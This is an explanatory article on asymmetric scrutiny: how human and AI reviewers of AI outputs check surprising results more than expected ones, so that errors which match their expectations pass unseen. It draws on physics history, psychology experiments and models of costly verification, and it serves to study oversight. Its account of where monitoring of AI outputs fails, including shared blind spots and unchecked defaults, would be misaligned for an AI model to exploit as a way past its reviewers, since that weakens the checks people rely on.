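# Asymmetric scrutiny in AI oversight: what passes when reviewers check only surprising outputs

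## What asymmetric scrutiny is

Asymmetric scrutiny is the habit of checking a result more closely when it conflicts with the reviewer's expectations than when it agrees with them. It matters for AI oversight because people receive more AI output than they can verify, and surprise is a natural cue for where to look. The habit saves effort, but it tends to miss errors that match what the reviewer expected.

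For example, an analyst at a mail-order firm might ask an AI system whether last year's March price rise reduced orders and whether the summer advertising campaign increased them. The system answers that the price rise reduced orders by 4%, which is about what the analyst expected, and that orders fell during the campaign, which makes no sense to the analyst. Both answers are wrong because the system left out all telephone orders. The analyst opens the query behind the advertising answer, finds the omission after twenty minutes and corrects it. The price answer goes to the board unchecked, and its error remains unless the analyst thinks to go back to it.

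### The terms

The analyst is a *reviewer*, meaning any person or AI system that decides whether to accept an AI output. The reviewer's *prior* is what they believed about the answer before seeing it, stated as a probability where possible, such as an 85% chance that the price rise had cut orders. An *expected* output agrees with the prior and a *surprising* output conflicts with it. *Scrutiny* is the effort a reviewer puts into checking an output. A person's scrutiny can be measured in minutes, tests run or sources opened, and a language model's in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it produces while working through a problem.

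The analyst made a *false acceptance* by passing the price answer, which was wrong. If the advertising answer had been right and the analyst had rejected it, that would have been a *false rejection*. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong, here one in two.

A detection rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer can raise it simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, therefore separates *discrimination*, how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, from the *threshold*, how readily the reviewer calls any output wrong. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones, and rejects 80 of the wrong and 10 of the right. After an embarrassing mistake the reviewer grows warier, and now rejects 90 of the wrong and 20 of the right. The usual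 measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It comes to about 2.1 both before and after. The warier reviewer catches ten more errors, pays for them with ten good outputs, and has become no better at telling the two apart. Rejecting 90 of the wrong outputs and still only 10 of the right ones would give a d′ of about 2.6, which is a real improvement.

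How closely a reviewer checks an output (scrutiny), whether they find its errors (detection) and whether they accept it (verdict) can vary independently. A reviewer may spend an hour on an output and miss its error, or reject it at a glance because the conclusion looks odd. Longer review times for surprising outputs therefore do not show that reviewers find more of the errors in them, and a higher rejection rate does not show that anyone checked them.

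Review of AI outputs currently takes several forms. Developers of language models pay people to score or compare answers, then train the models towards the preferred ones. In software, an engineer reads a change that an AI system has proposed to a program, usually alongside automated tests, before merging it. *AI judges*, language models that grade the outputs of other models, do a growing share of the work, sometimes with tools for running code or searching for sources. A judge costs less than a person and can read every output, but reading an output doesn't verify it. Like a human reviewer, a judge can do only a limited amount of reasoning and has priors, which in its case come from training.

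### Millikan's electron and the numbers that came after

The best-known statement of the idea predates AI review by decades and concerns the charge of the electron. In the 1910s the American physicist Robert Millikan measured that charge by watching tiny charged oil drops move through air between two metal plates. His result was about 0.6% too low because he used a slightly wrong value for the viscosity of air.

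Feynman (1974) described what happened next in *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Later measurements came out a little above Millikan's, then a little above that, until they settled at the higher figure. According to Feynman, physicists behaved like the analyst with the two sales figures. When they got a number well above Millikan's, they assumed there was a mistake and searched until they found a reason for one, but when they got a number close to his, they "didn't look so hard."

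The published numbers fit this story poorly. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) gathers the values its compiler could trace. The measurements from 1917 to 1937, excluding survey articles, are listed below. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulomb) | Gap from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 | −0.6% |
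| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 | −0.6% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 | −0.2% |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 | +0.1% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.6028 | under 0.1% |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 | under 0.1% |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 1.6030 | +0.1% |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop, new viscosity | 1.6071 | +0.3% |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 | −1.1% |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 | −0.1% |

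The list has a gap of eleven years, then a jump within three years as a new technique arrived, then scatter on both sides of the modern value, rather than a long upward creep. Selecting only certain rows can make the creep appear. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that repeats Feynman's account, cites only Wadlund, Bäcklin's first value and Bearden's first value, which do climb in order. The paper attributes the delay to Millikan reporting too narrow a margin of error. This matters because too much confidence in a prior makes a correct result look like a mistake.

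The new technique measured the electron's charge e indirectly. *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the Faraday constant F (the electric charge carried by one mole of singly charged particles) equals the Avogadro constant N (the number of particles in a mole) times e. X-rays gave the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and hence N. Electrochemistry gave F, and dividing F by N gave e without using the viscosity of air.

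The historical record does contain open resistance to the higher number. In a 1929 survey of the physical constants, Raymond Birge of Berkeley reasoned that pioneering work like Bäcklin's probably hid unsuspected errors. Birge noted that including Bäcklin's value would leave the average "suspiciously high," dropped it, and kept Wadlund's X-ray value, which agreed with Millikan's. DuMond, who was a graduate student at Millikan's institute when the dispute began, recalled in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* that Millikan "held tenaciously" to the oil-drop figure. Millikan argued that X-rays sampled only the surface of a crystal, where the spacing of atoms might be unusual. Experiments by DuMond and colleagues ruled out that explanation, and in 1936 Millikan conceded that the value had to change. Physicists then traced most of the discrepancy to the viscosity figure,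 which rested almost entirely on a measurement by one of Millikan's students.

Feynman seems to have been roughly right about the attitude but wrong about the curve of published values. Birge did apply a tougher standard to the surprising number, but he did so in print, gave a reason, and was judging a method that really was new. A table of published values can't show whether other experimenters quietly corrected their results until they were close to Millikan's, because abandoned numbers never reach a journal. The disagreement between the two methods was also useful, because it eventually led people to recheck the viscosity of air. This history is often confused with a separate dispute over whether Millikan improperly left out some of the oil drops, which has no bearing on how later physicists checked their work. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, judges that Millikan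 appears to have crossed the line into fraud by discarding a few drops because their charges were too far from the expected value, whereas Goodstein, in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan*, finds the allegations against Millikan unreasonably harsh.

Jeng gives cases that fit the idea better. Nichols and Hull, the first to measure the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later found that the calculations used a wrong constant and logarithms to the wrong base, and contained several unit errors. Correcting these mistakes widened the gap from theory to 10%. Jeng suggests that Nichols and Hull would have checked the arithmetic more carefully if similar mistakes had pushed the result away from Maxwell's theory. That is a plausible guess, and the errors are not in doubt. The American physicist Samuel Barnett first measured the electron's g-factor,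 a magnetic property, as 2.0 and 2.3, close to the correct figure of about 2. After hearing that Einstein and de Haas had found about 1, Barnett repeated the work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

### An argument about bugs

In 2010 a researcher writing as neq1 on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning and AI, applied the same idea to computer code. *Error detection bias in research* starts from neq1's personal experience of going back through a program when the results look odd, and sometimes finding a bug, but not doing so when the results look normal.

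The post gives an example from medical statistics. A researcher expects an exposure to multiply the risk of a disease by about 1.5, and would accept any estimate between 0.9 and 2.0 without much suspicion. Suppose the researcher's program has a bug that shifts the estimate. If the shifted estimate falls outside that range, the researcher searches hard and has a good chance of finding the bug. If it falls inside, the researcher checks only casually and probably misses the bug. The bug does the most damage when the true value is outside the range and the bug moves the estimate inside it, because the researcher then mistakes a real discovery for confirmation of what everyone thought and has no reason to look again.

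From this, neq1 concludes that published articles should contain errors at a higher rate when their results match their authors' expectations. That conclusion needs another premise, because surprising results may be wrong more often to begin with, and extra checking would then have to more than remove the difference. The reasoning supports a narrower claim, that an error of a given kind is more likely to survive when its output looks normal. The post offered no data, only a guess that coding errors affect at least 20% of published studies, but researchers have since tested the narrower claim by planting a coding mistake.

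Readers of the post objected that correct answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a serious bug will usually produce something absurd rather than something that matches intuition. The objection applies equally to AI outputs. It is fair for gross failures, but has less force for errors that shift a figure by a few percent, and almost none for questions with only two or three possible answers, where a wrong answer can match the prior by luck. Another reader noticed that uneven checking can bias a result even when every individual correction is sound. A programmer who fixes only the bugs that push the estimate in the unwanted direction will end up near the expected number with half of the bugs still in place. Particle physicists guard against this by hiding the true result from themselves until the analysis is final.

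### What the psychology experiments measured

Psychologists had by then been studying the habit for almost thirty years. The clearest demonstration of uneven effort is in *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992). Participants took what they believed was a saliva test for an enzyme deficiency, but the test strip was ordinary paper that could not change colour. The experimenters told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and others that it meant they had the deficiency, so only the meaning of the result differed. Participants who got the bad news took longer to decide that the test was complete and were more likely to test themselves again. They also named more irregularities in their recent lives that might have upset the result, and they rated the test as less accurate. In another of the paper's experiments, participants chose the more intelligent of two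 students as a future work partner. They needed less information to conclude that a dislikable student was the less intelligent one than to conclude the opposite.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A disconfirmation bias in the evaluation of arguments*, studied opinions rather than test results. They first recorded what participants believed about contested issues such as the death penalty, and later had them judge short arguments on both sides. Participants spent more time on the arguments that contradicted their beliefs, had more thoughts aimed at refuting them, and rated them as weaker. The size and form of the effect varied with how strongly people felt about the issue. Edwards and Smith proposed that people deliberately search their memory for material against an argument when it clashes with their beliefs, but not when it agrees with them.

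Both papers show differences in scrutiny and in verdict. They provide little evidence about detection, because the paper strip had no true result to discover and an argument about the death penalty has no agreed score. Measuring detection requires tasks with right answers, such as logic puzzles.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. In one problem, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Across the experiments, participants accepted 71% of invalid conclusions that were believable but only 10% of those that were unbelievable. They accepted 89% of valid conclusions that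 were believable and 56% of those that were not.

Belief affected the verdicts, but logic also mattered more when the conclusion was unbelievable. The gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and 18 points for believable ones. Evans and colleagues proposed one explanation, later known as *selective scrutiny*, in which people accept a believable conclusion without examining the logic and examine the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. This is an example of asymmetric scrutiny, and it would explain why people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

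The selective scrutiny account does not fully fit its own data. If people never examined the logic behind believable conclusions, validity should have made no difference to them, but it made a difference of 18 points. The account also implies that people spend longer on unbelievable conclusions, and Thompson and colleagues (2003), in *Syllogistic reasoning time*, did not find the extra time. Ball and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning*, tracked eye movements and found that people looked longer at the premises when logic and belief disagreed, both for unbelievable conclusions that followed and for believable conclusions that did not. In the second case, people must have picked up some sign of the faulty logic, which is hard to reconcile with accepting such conclusions without checking the logic.

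Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, questioned whether people reason any differently about believable and unbelievable conclusions. They collected confidence ratings, which allow a fuller estimate of discrimination and threshold than yes-or-no answers do, and concluded that believability shifts the threshold but does not affect discrimination. On this view, people are more willing to accept believable conclusions, and comparing raw percentages makes that look like better logic on the unbelievable ones. Klauer and Kellen (2011) disputed the statistical analysis, and the debate has continued. For oversight, there is a fairly good case that people work harder against claims they dislike, but a much weaker one that the extra work makes them better at finding errors.

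### Surprise, preference and trust

These experiments also mix surprise with preference, which a review process needs to distinguish. A bad medical result is unwelcome, and to a student who feels healthy it is also surprising. In AI review, a result is often only one of these. An engineer who expects a hurried program to fail its tests, but badly wants to ship it, will find a pass both surprising and welcome. The engineer should investigate the pass if surprise drives scrutiny, but ship the program if preference does. Showing reviewers their own past mistakes might correct an overconfident prior, but it would do little to reduce the bias of someone with a stake in the answer.

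*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, is a broader concept, and it can occur even when reviewers check everything with equal effort. After Galileo reported two moons around Saturn, other early astronomers drew the planet with two large moons. Jeng cites historical work that attributes this error to the influence of Galileo's report rather than to the telescopes, and it could have happened without anyone skipping a check. Asymmetric scrutiny can also occur without any bias in how a reviewer reads the evidence. A reviewer with time for ten checks may use them all on surprising outputs, reasoning soundly that those are the most likely to be wrong, and then judge each one impartially.

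*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. It can lead reviewers to stop checking outputs altogether, even surprising ones. If the analyst at the mail-order firm had trusted the system on everything, the advertising answer would have gone to the board as well, and nobody would have found the missing telephone orders.

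## Deciding which outputs to check, and counting the errors that pass

Checking surprising outputs first may be reasonable, because an answer that conflicts with a sound prior is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it, even if the system makes mistakes at the same rate on every question. But the remaining errors are then mostly in outputs that nobody checked, so the reviewer cannot count them.

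### Why surprise is a reason to check

Take a yes-or-no question and an AI system that answers it correctly with probability a, whatever the truth is. Let q be the reviewer's prior for the answer that the system gave. If that answer is true, the system got it right, and the probability of this is aq. If it is false, the system made a mistake, and the probability of that is (1 − a)(1 − q). The chance that the output is wrong is the share of the total that comes from mistakes:

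P(wrong given the output) = (1 − a)(1 − q) / [aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)]

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. An answer that the reviewer thought 90% likely is wrong in 1.2% of cases, and one that the reviewer thought 10% likely is wrong in 50%. If the reviewer had no view either way (q = 0.5), the formula gives the system's ordinary error rate of 10%. The analyst at the mail-order firm put an 85% chance on the price rise having cut orders. If this system answered that the price rise had cut orders, the answer would have a 1.9% chance of being wrong, while the opposite answer would have a 39% chance.

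The formula uses a single accuracy figure, but many systems output yes more readily than no. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) instead uses one accuracy rate for cases where the truth is yes and another for cases where it is no. Suppose a system outputs yes for 98% of true claims and 30% of false ones. When it outputs yes for a claim with a 90% prior, it is wrong 3.3% of the time, nearly three times the figure above. The paper notes that in practice these rates generally have to come from items that a person has verified. A reviewer who verifies only surprising outputs has no verified items among the expected ones.

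A 50% chance of error is a good reason to check a surprising output, but not to reject it unread, because the output is just as likely to be right. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly describes a dogmatist who believes that capital punishment deters murder, concludes that any evidence against this must be misleading, and ignores it. According to Kelly, people in experiments typically pay more attention to the evidence against their view. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) attributes to Kelly the position that this extra attention is rational in practice. The formula supports spending more effort on surprising outputs, but not dismissing them as the dogmatist would.

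### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss if the error passes > cost of the check

Suppose a full check costs $20 and catches 90% of errors, and an error that passes costs $300 more than fixing it would have. The check pays if the chance of error is above 20 / (0.9 × 300), or about 7.4%. For yes-or-no answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, that means checking any answer the reviewer thought beforehand was less than 58% likely.

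Checks also vary in depth. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to chains of AI agents where each builds on the previous one's work. Checking one level deeper is worthwhile if the extra resources it takes are worth no more than the product of the loss from an error, the chance that the incoming work is wrong, and the gain in detection. The paper also accounts for the chance that the agent will introduce an error of its own, which checking its input can't prevent.

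A reviewer could start with a quick look that costs $10 and catches half of the errors. For an output with a 40% chance of being wrong, the quick look saves $60 on average, and going on to the full check saves another $48 for another $10. For an output with a 5% chance of being wrong, the quick look saves only $7.50, and going on to the full check brings the total saving to $13.50 for $20, so neither pays. Even those savings may be too high. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who hand tasks to an AI system. In that model, early checking finds conspicuous errors, while deeper checking means recomputing the answer, comparing it with outside sources or asking an expert. Errors that match the reviewer's expectations are seldom conspicuous, so a quick look probably catches fewer than half of them.

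A reviewer can also reject an output without checking it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out the best policy for a reviewer who has a cheap score for every output and a costly check that settles whether the output is correct. The reviewer accepts outputs that score above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and checks the rest. For example, if rejecting a correct output costs $60 and a perfect check costs $20, rejecting becomes cheaper than checking once the chance of error passes two-thirds. The best outputs to check are therefore not always the most surprising ones.

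This result assumes a *calibrated* score, meaning that 90% of the outputs it rates as 90% likely to be right are right. The score must also separate good outputs from bad ones. A score that gave every output the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to check. Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of the policy that adjusts its cut-offs as it goes. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the low-effort scores separated right moves from wrong ones well, the policy solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 high-effort checks per puzzle. Checking every move solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive, the policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. A reviewer's prior is also a low-effort score, and its usefulness for deciding what to check depends on how well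 it is calibrated and how well it separates good outputs from bad ones.

Economists have studied costly verification since Townsend's work in 1979, and one of their results resembles checking only surprising outputs. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers problems such as a government deciding which town should get a hospital. Every town wants the hospital and knows better than the government how much use it would get there, but the government can investigate a town's claim at a cost. The best policy names one favoured town and a threshold. If no other town's claimed value, minus the cost of investigating it, is above the threshold, the favoured town gets the hospital without any check. Otherwise the government investigates the town with the highest claim, and that town gets the hospital if the claim is true. A town is more likely to be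 the favoured one if it is expensive to investigate and if its value is high and predictable.

The best policy can thus include accepting a default unchecked and investigating only the claims that would overturn it. In the model, the towns report honestly because a false claim would fail the investigation, so the government never actually catches a lie. But the possibility of a check doesn't keep an AI system from misreading a table, so the result of Ben-Porath and colleagues doesn't show that an unchecked default in AI review contains few errors.

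### An example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 outputs. Of these, 100 are surprising, and 40 of those are wrong. The other 900 are expected, and 45 of those are wrong. The costs are the same as before. A full check costs $20 and prevents an average of $108 in losses on a surprising output and $13.50 on an expected one, so the reviewer checks all the surprising outputs and none of the others.

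Surprise is a useful guide here. The 100 checks catch 36 errors. A random sample of 100 outputs would have included about 10 surprising and 90 expected ones, and checking them would have caught about 8 errors.

Even so, 49 of the 85 errors pass. Four are in surprising outputs, where the check missed them, and 45 are in expected outputs, which the reviewer doesn't check. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors in surprising outputs but only 42% of all errors.

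Now suppose the errors among the expected outputs double from 45 to 90, perhaps because an update made the system worse at routine questions. The reviewer follows the same policy.

| | Before | After | In the reviewer's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs received | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Surprising outputs checked | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Errors found | 36 | 36 | Yes |
| Errors passed | 49 | 94 | No |
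| Detection rate | 42% | 28% | No |

The reviewer's records stay the same, but the right policy has changed. A full check on an expected output costs $20 and now prevents $27 of losses. Checking all 900 would cost $18,000 and prevent $24,300 of losses, compared with $12,150 before the update.

Reviewers can also misjudge the system's error rate from these records. Counting every unchecked output as correct gives 3.6%, but the true rate is 8.5% before the update and 13% after it. Assuming that the checked outputs are typical gives 36%. Statisticians can correct such estimates if the reviewer has also checked some randomly chosen outputs.

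### When the policy fails

Choosing which outputs to check by how surprising they are works badly if reviewers never check expected outputs, if the prior is wrong, if reviewers make the same mistakes as the system, or if errors in expected outputs do more harm than other errors.

The doubled errors went unnoticed because reviewers never checked expected outputs. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail until trial would have appeared in court.

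Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem *verification bias*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be biased when only selected patients receive the definitive test. The reviewer with 1,000 outputs has the same difficulty judging how well surprise identifies errors. Surprise identified 40 of the 85 errors before the update and 40 of the 130 after it, but it appears to have identified them all because the records include only errors found in surprising outputs.

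A careful reviewer could allow for what the records leave out, but people rarely do so in experiments. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, had participants recommend either a risky project or a safe one with a known return in each of 100 rounds. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Participants saw the risky project's result only when it went ahead. In one version, the computers tended to back good projects, so the ones that went ahead were better than average. Participants treated the success rate they saw as the rate for all risky projects, and recommended the risky project too often. They could have corrected for this by looking only at rounds when their own vote had decided the outcome. Almost nobody fully did, although many gave those rounds extra weight.

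Enke (2020) made the selection rule explicit in *What You See Is All There Is*. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers that agreed with the guess and held back most or all of those that disagreed. Suppose a participant guessed "above", saw 130, 110, 150 and 110, and knew two numbers were missing. The visible numbers average 125. The missing numbers must be below 100, so their expected average is 70 and the best estimate for all six is about 107.

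Participants had to pass a test on these rules before they could start, yet a large share averaged only the numbers on the screen. Reminding them to think about the numbers they could not see cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that many had not considered those numbers. A review record also has missing data, and usually nobody has explained the rule that determined what was left out.

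Reviewers may count unchecked outputs as successes. The paper *Why don't they learn* suggests that managers who choose job candidates often hear nothing more about the people they reject and probably assume they were right to reject them. Counting these decisions as correct then makes the managers more confident in their judgement. A reviewer who passes 900 expected outputs and hears no complaints could gain confidence in the same way.

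Checking only surprising outputs does correct some false beliefs. Of the 100 surprising outputs in the example, 60 were right, and a reviewer who checks them should learn from those 60. But when an output matches a false belief, the reviewer expects it and doesn't check it, so the belief goes uncorrected. As a remedy, Kiyani and colleagues' policy sends a small random share of the outputs it would have accepted or rejected outright to the resource-intensive check. They point out that without these random checks, a system could end up accepting nearly everything, and nothing would reveal that it was accepting too many errors.

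A wrong prior can remove the advantage of checking by surprise, or reverse it. Suppose a reviewer thinks claims of a certain kind are 90% likely to be true, when only half of them are. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer will calculate a 1.2% chance of error for answers that agree with the prior and a 50% chance for answers that conflict with it. The real chance is 10% for both, so choosing outputs by surprise finds no more errors than choosing at random. If only 30% of the claims are true, answers that agree with the prior are wrong 21% of the time, while the conflicting answers, which are the only ones the reviewer checks, are wrong 4.5% of the time.

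A reviewer's prior may also depend only on the order in which outputs arrived. Suppose that two equally reliable AI systems report on the same supplier, and one finds it solvent while the other finds it close to bankruptcy. A reviewer with no opinion accepts whichever report comes first, then finds the other surprising and checks it. Kelly uses a similar case, with two equally reliable authorities, to show what is wrong with dogmatism. Checking is better than dogmatism because the reviewer may still accept the later report, but the earlier one goes unchecked.

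Wrong priors can also mislead reviewers about the system itself. People often judge a source's reliability by whether it agrees with what they already think. In an example from *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), someone who hears that the Earth is flat becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the speaker. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that judging sources this way can be rational for a person who isn't sure how the source works, and that it leads to a form of confirmation bias.

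Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is right nine times in ten, and a 20% chance that it is guessing. If the system gives an answer that the reviewer thought 90% likely, the 80% rises to 87%. If it instead gives one that the reviewer thought 10% likely, the 80% falls to 59%, and a second such answer, on a separate question, lowers it to 34%. If both surprising answers were right, the system has lost most of its credibility even though it made no mistake. Checking them would restore that credibility, which is a reason to check surprising outputs. But wrong answers that the reviewer expected also raise the reviewer's confidence, and no check follows to lower it again.

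The effect can be large even if the reviewer's bias is small. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) shows this in a model of people who use their own reasoning to judge news sources. Suppose a person's unaided judgements have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. They would then have a correlation of 0.1 with a perfect source and zero with a worthless one. If a bias that the person shares with the worthless source adds 0.05, that source looks halfway between worthless and perfect. The less a reviewer knows about a subject, the more a slight shared bias distorts their trust. In the model, people can also become overconfident in their own reasoning, and seeing a wider range of sources does not always help. These results are mathematical and depend on the assumption that people underestimate their own bias.

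The formula at the start of this section also assumes that the system's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. They often have a common cause, such as a popular but mistaken textbook, and training the system on the reviewer's verdicts can increase the overlap. The system is then most likely to be wrong in the way the reviewer expects.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how shared mistakes affect selective checking. In their model, nine AI agents vote yes or no. Each is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can overrule the majority, but it can check only about a quarter of the cases. Checking the cases with the closest votes relies on disagreement among the agents,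 much as checking surprising outputs relies on disagreement between the system and the reviewer.

| Agents' error rate when they share bad evidence | Final error, close votes checked | Final error, random checks | Unanimous votes that are wrong before checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 24% |

Checking close votes is better than checking at random when the bad evidence misleads 80% of the agents on average, but worse when it misleads 90%, because the agents then often agree unanimously on the wrong answer. In the 90% case, the best policy checks unanimous votes first and reduces the final error to 6.73%.

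Krishnamaneni and Kurni also consider a verifier that always falls for the same bad evidence as the agents. If the agents are wrong 80% of the time when they see that evidence, checking every case leaves 11.80% of the verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.57% with no checking. Similarly, more scrutiny from a human reviewer won't help if the reviewer has the same misconception as the system. The figures come from a simplified model, not a deployed system, but they show that the value of disagreement as a cue depends on how often everyone is wrong together. A reviewer can't learn how often that happens by checking only disagreements.

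Finally, a reviewer who goes by surprise alone considers the chance of error but not the loss, and errors in expected outputs may cost more than others. The calculation for the 1,000 outputs assumed a loss of $300 per error, so a 5% chance of error did not justify a check. If an error in an expected output costs more than about $444, a 5% chance does justify one. For example, a system that screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations might nearly always find none. A false alarm would then be surprising but take a pharmacist only a few minutes, while a missed interaction would look like a routine result and could put a patient in hospital.

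### The kinds of error that pass

Shared misconceptions are the hardest to catch, because the mistake agrees with what the reviewer already believes. Suppose an AI system drafts a museum label saying that medieval window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows. Glass does not flow measurably at room temperature, and the uneven thickness comes from how glassmakers made the panes. A curator who learned the same story at school will see nothing to check, and might approve the label even after reading it closely.

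A system can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. It might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, and a teacher who looks only at answers will accept it. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which should be 1/2. Accepting the first answer does no harm, but it leaves the teacher trusting a method that will fail elsewhere. Kelly writes that people are significantly better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion. The dispute over the logic puzzles makes that less certain, but either way people more often accept faulty reasoning when it leads to a believable conclusion.

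Omissions give the reviewer nothing to be surprised by. An AI summary of a lease might correctly report the rent, deposit and notice period, all as the tenant expected, but leave out a clause that automatically renews the lease for five years. To discover the missing clause, the tenant would have to read the lease or ask what leases usually contain. Enke's reminder suggests that a prompt to think about missing information can help, though his participants knew that some numbers were missing and a tenant may have no such warning.

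Small errors in the direction the reviewer hopes for tend to look reasonable. For example, an AI system preparing a forecast for a charity with a $900,000 budget might count a $6,000 grant twice, turning a $4,000 deficit into a $2,000 surplus. The director was hoping to break even and approves the forecast. If the system had left the grant out instead, the forecast would have shown a $10,000 deficit, and the director would probably have checked it line by line.

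Errors like these can add up across many outputs. Suppose that 100 departments of equal size each receive a revenue forecast that is off by 2%, half of them too high and half too low. The total is about right because the errors cancel. If reviewers then fix only the 50 disappointing forecasts, which are the ones that are too low, they halve the number of errors but leave the total 1% too high.

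## How people check code, analyses and manuscripts

In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested whether applicants for research posts at the World Bank would miss more errors in results they expected. They planted a mistake and varied only the result it produced. The applicants seemed slightly more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected, but the evidence for that difference is weak, and about nine in ten missed it either way.

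### A mistake in a recruitment test

The applicants took a data-analysis test in 2024 or 2025, and 1,036 of them let the researchers use their answers. The test described a made-up trial of a teaching programme in which some schools matched lessons to their pupils' level and others taught as before. The applicants had to estimate how much the programme changed language scores.

Ferman and Finamor first set a common expectation by showing applicants the results of six real trials of similar programmes, all of which had raised scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary). Each applicant then set a slider to the effect they expected, from −0.30 to +0.30. More than 87% chose a value within the range of the six trials.

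The mistake was to count missing scores, which were coded as 99, as real marks. A data dictionary explained the code, and real scores ran only from −6 to 6. Without the 99s, the data showed no effect from the programme. A few extra 99s in the schools with the programme made it look helpful, and a few extra in the other schools made it look harmful.

Applicants analysed data from two states. For one group, leaving the 99s in produced a harmful effect in the first state and a helpful one in the second. The other group saw these results in the reverse order. Applicants could revise their answers at the end, and recruiters marked only the final versions, so neither order gave anyone an advantage. The experiment used applicants' initial answers.

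| | Unexpected result first | Expected result first |
|---|---|---|
| First state, 99s left in | −0.16 | +0.15 |
| Second state, 99s left in | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Either state, 99s removed | About 0 | About 0 |
| Caught the error in the first state | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Caught it only in the second state | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The bug behind the expected result of +0.15 is the kind that neq1 considered most harmful. It replaces a true but surprising finding of no effect with a figure that agrees with the six trials.

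Ferman and Finamor divided applicants into four types: those who always catch the error, those who never do, those who catch it only if it produces an unexpected result, and those who catch it when the two states give opposite results. The experiment aimed to estimate the share of the third type. In the first state, only applicants who always catch the error should have caught it after seeing the expected result. After seeing the unexpected result, the third type should have caught it too. The difference in detection rates between the two groups therefore estimates the third type's share.

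The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a regression. In the first state, the comparison that Ferman and Finamor had registered in advance showed a gap of 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). Because so few people caught the error, even a sample this large gives only a rough estimate. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in the opposite direction to 5 points in the observed direction.

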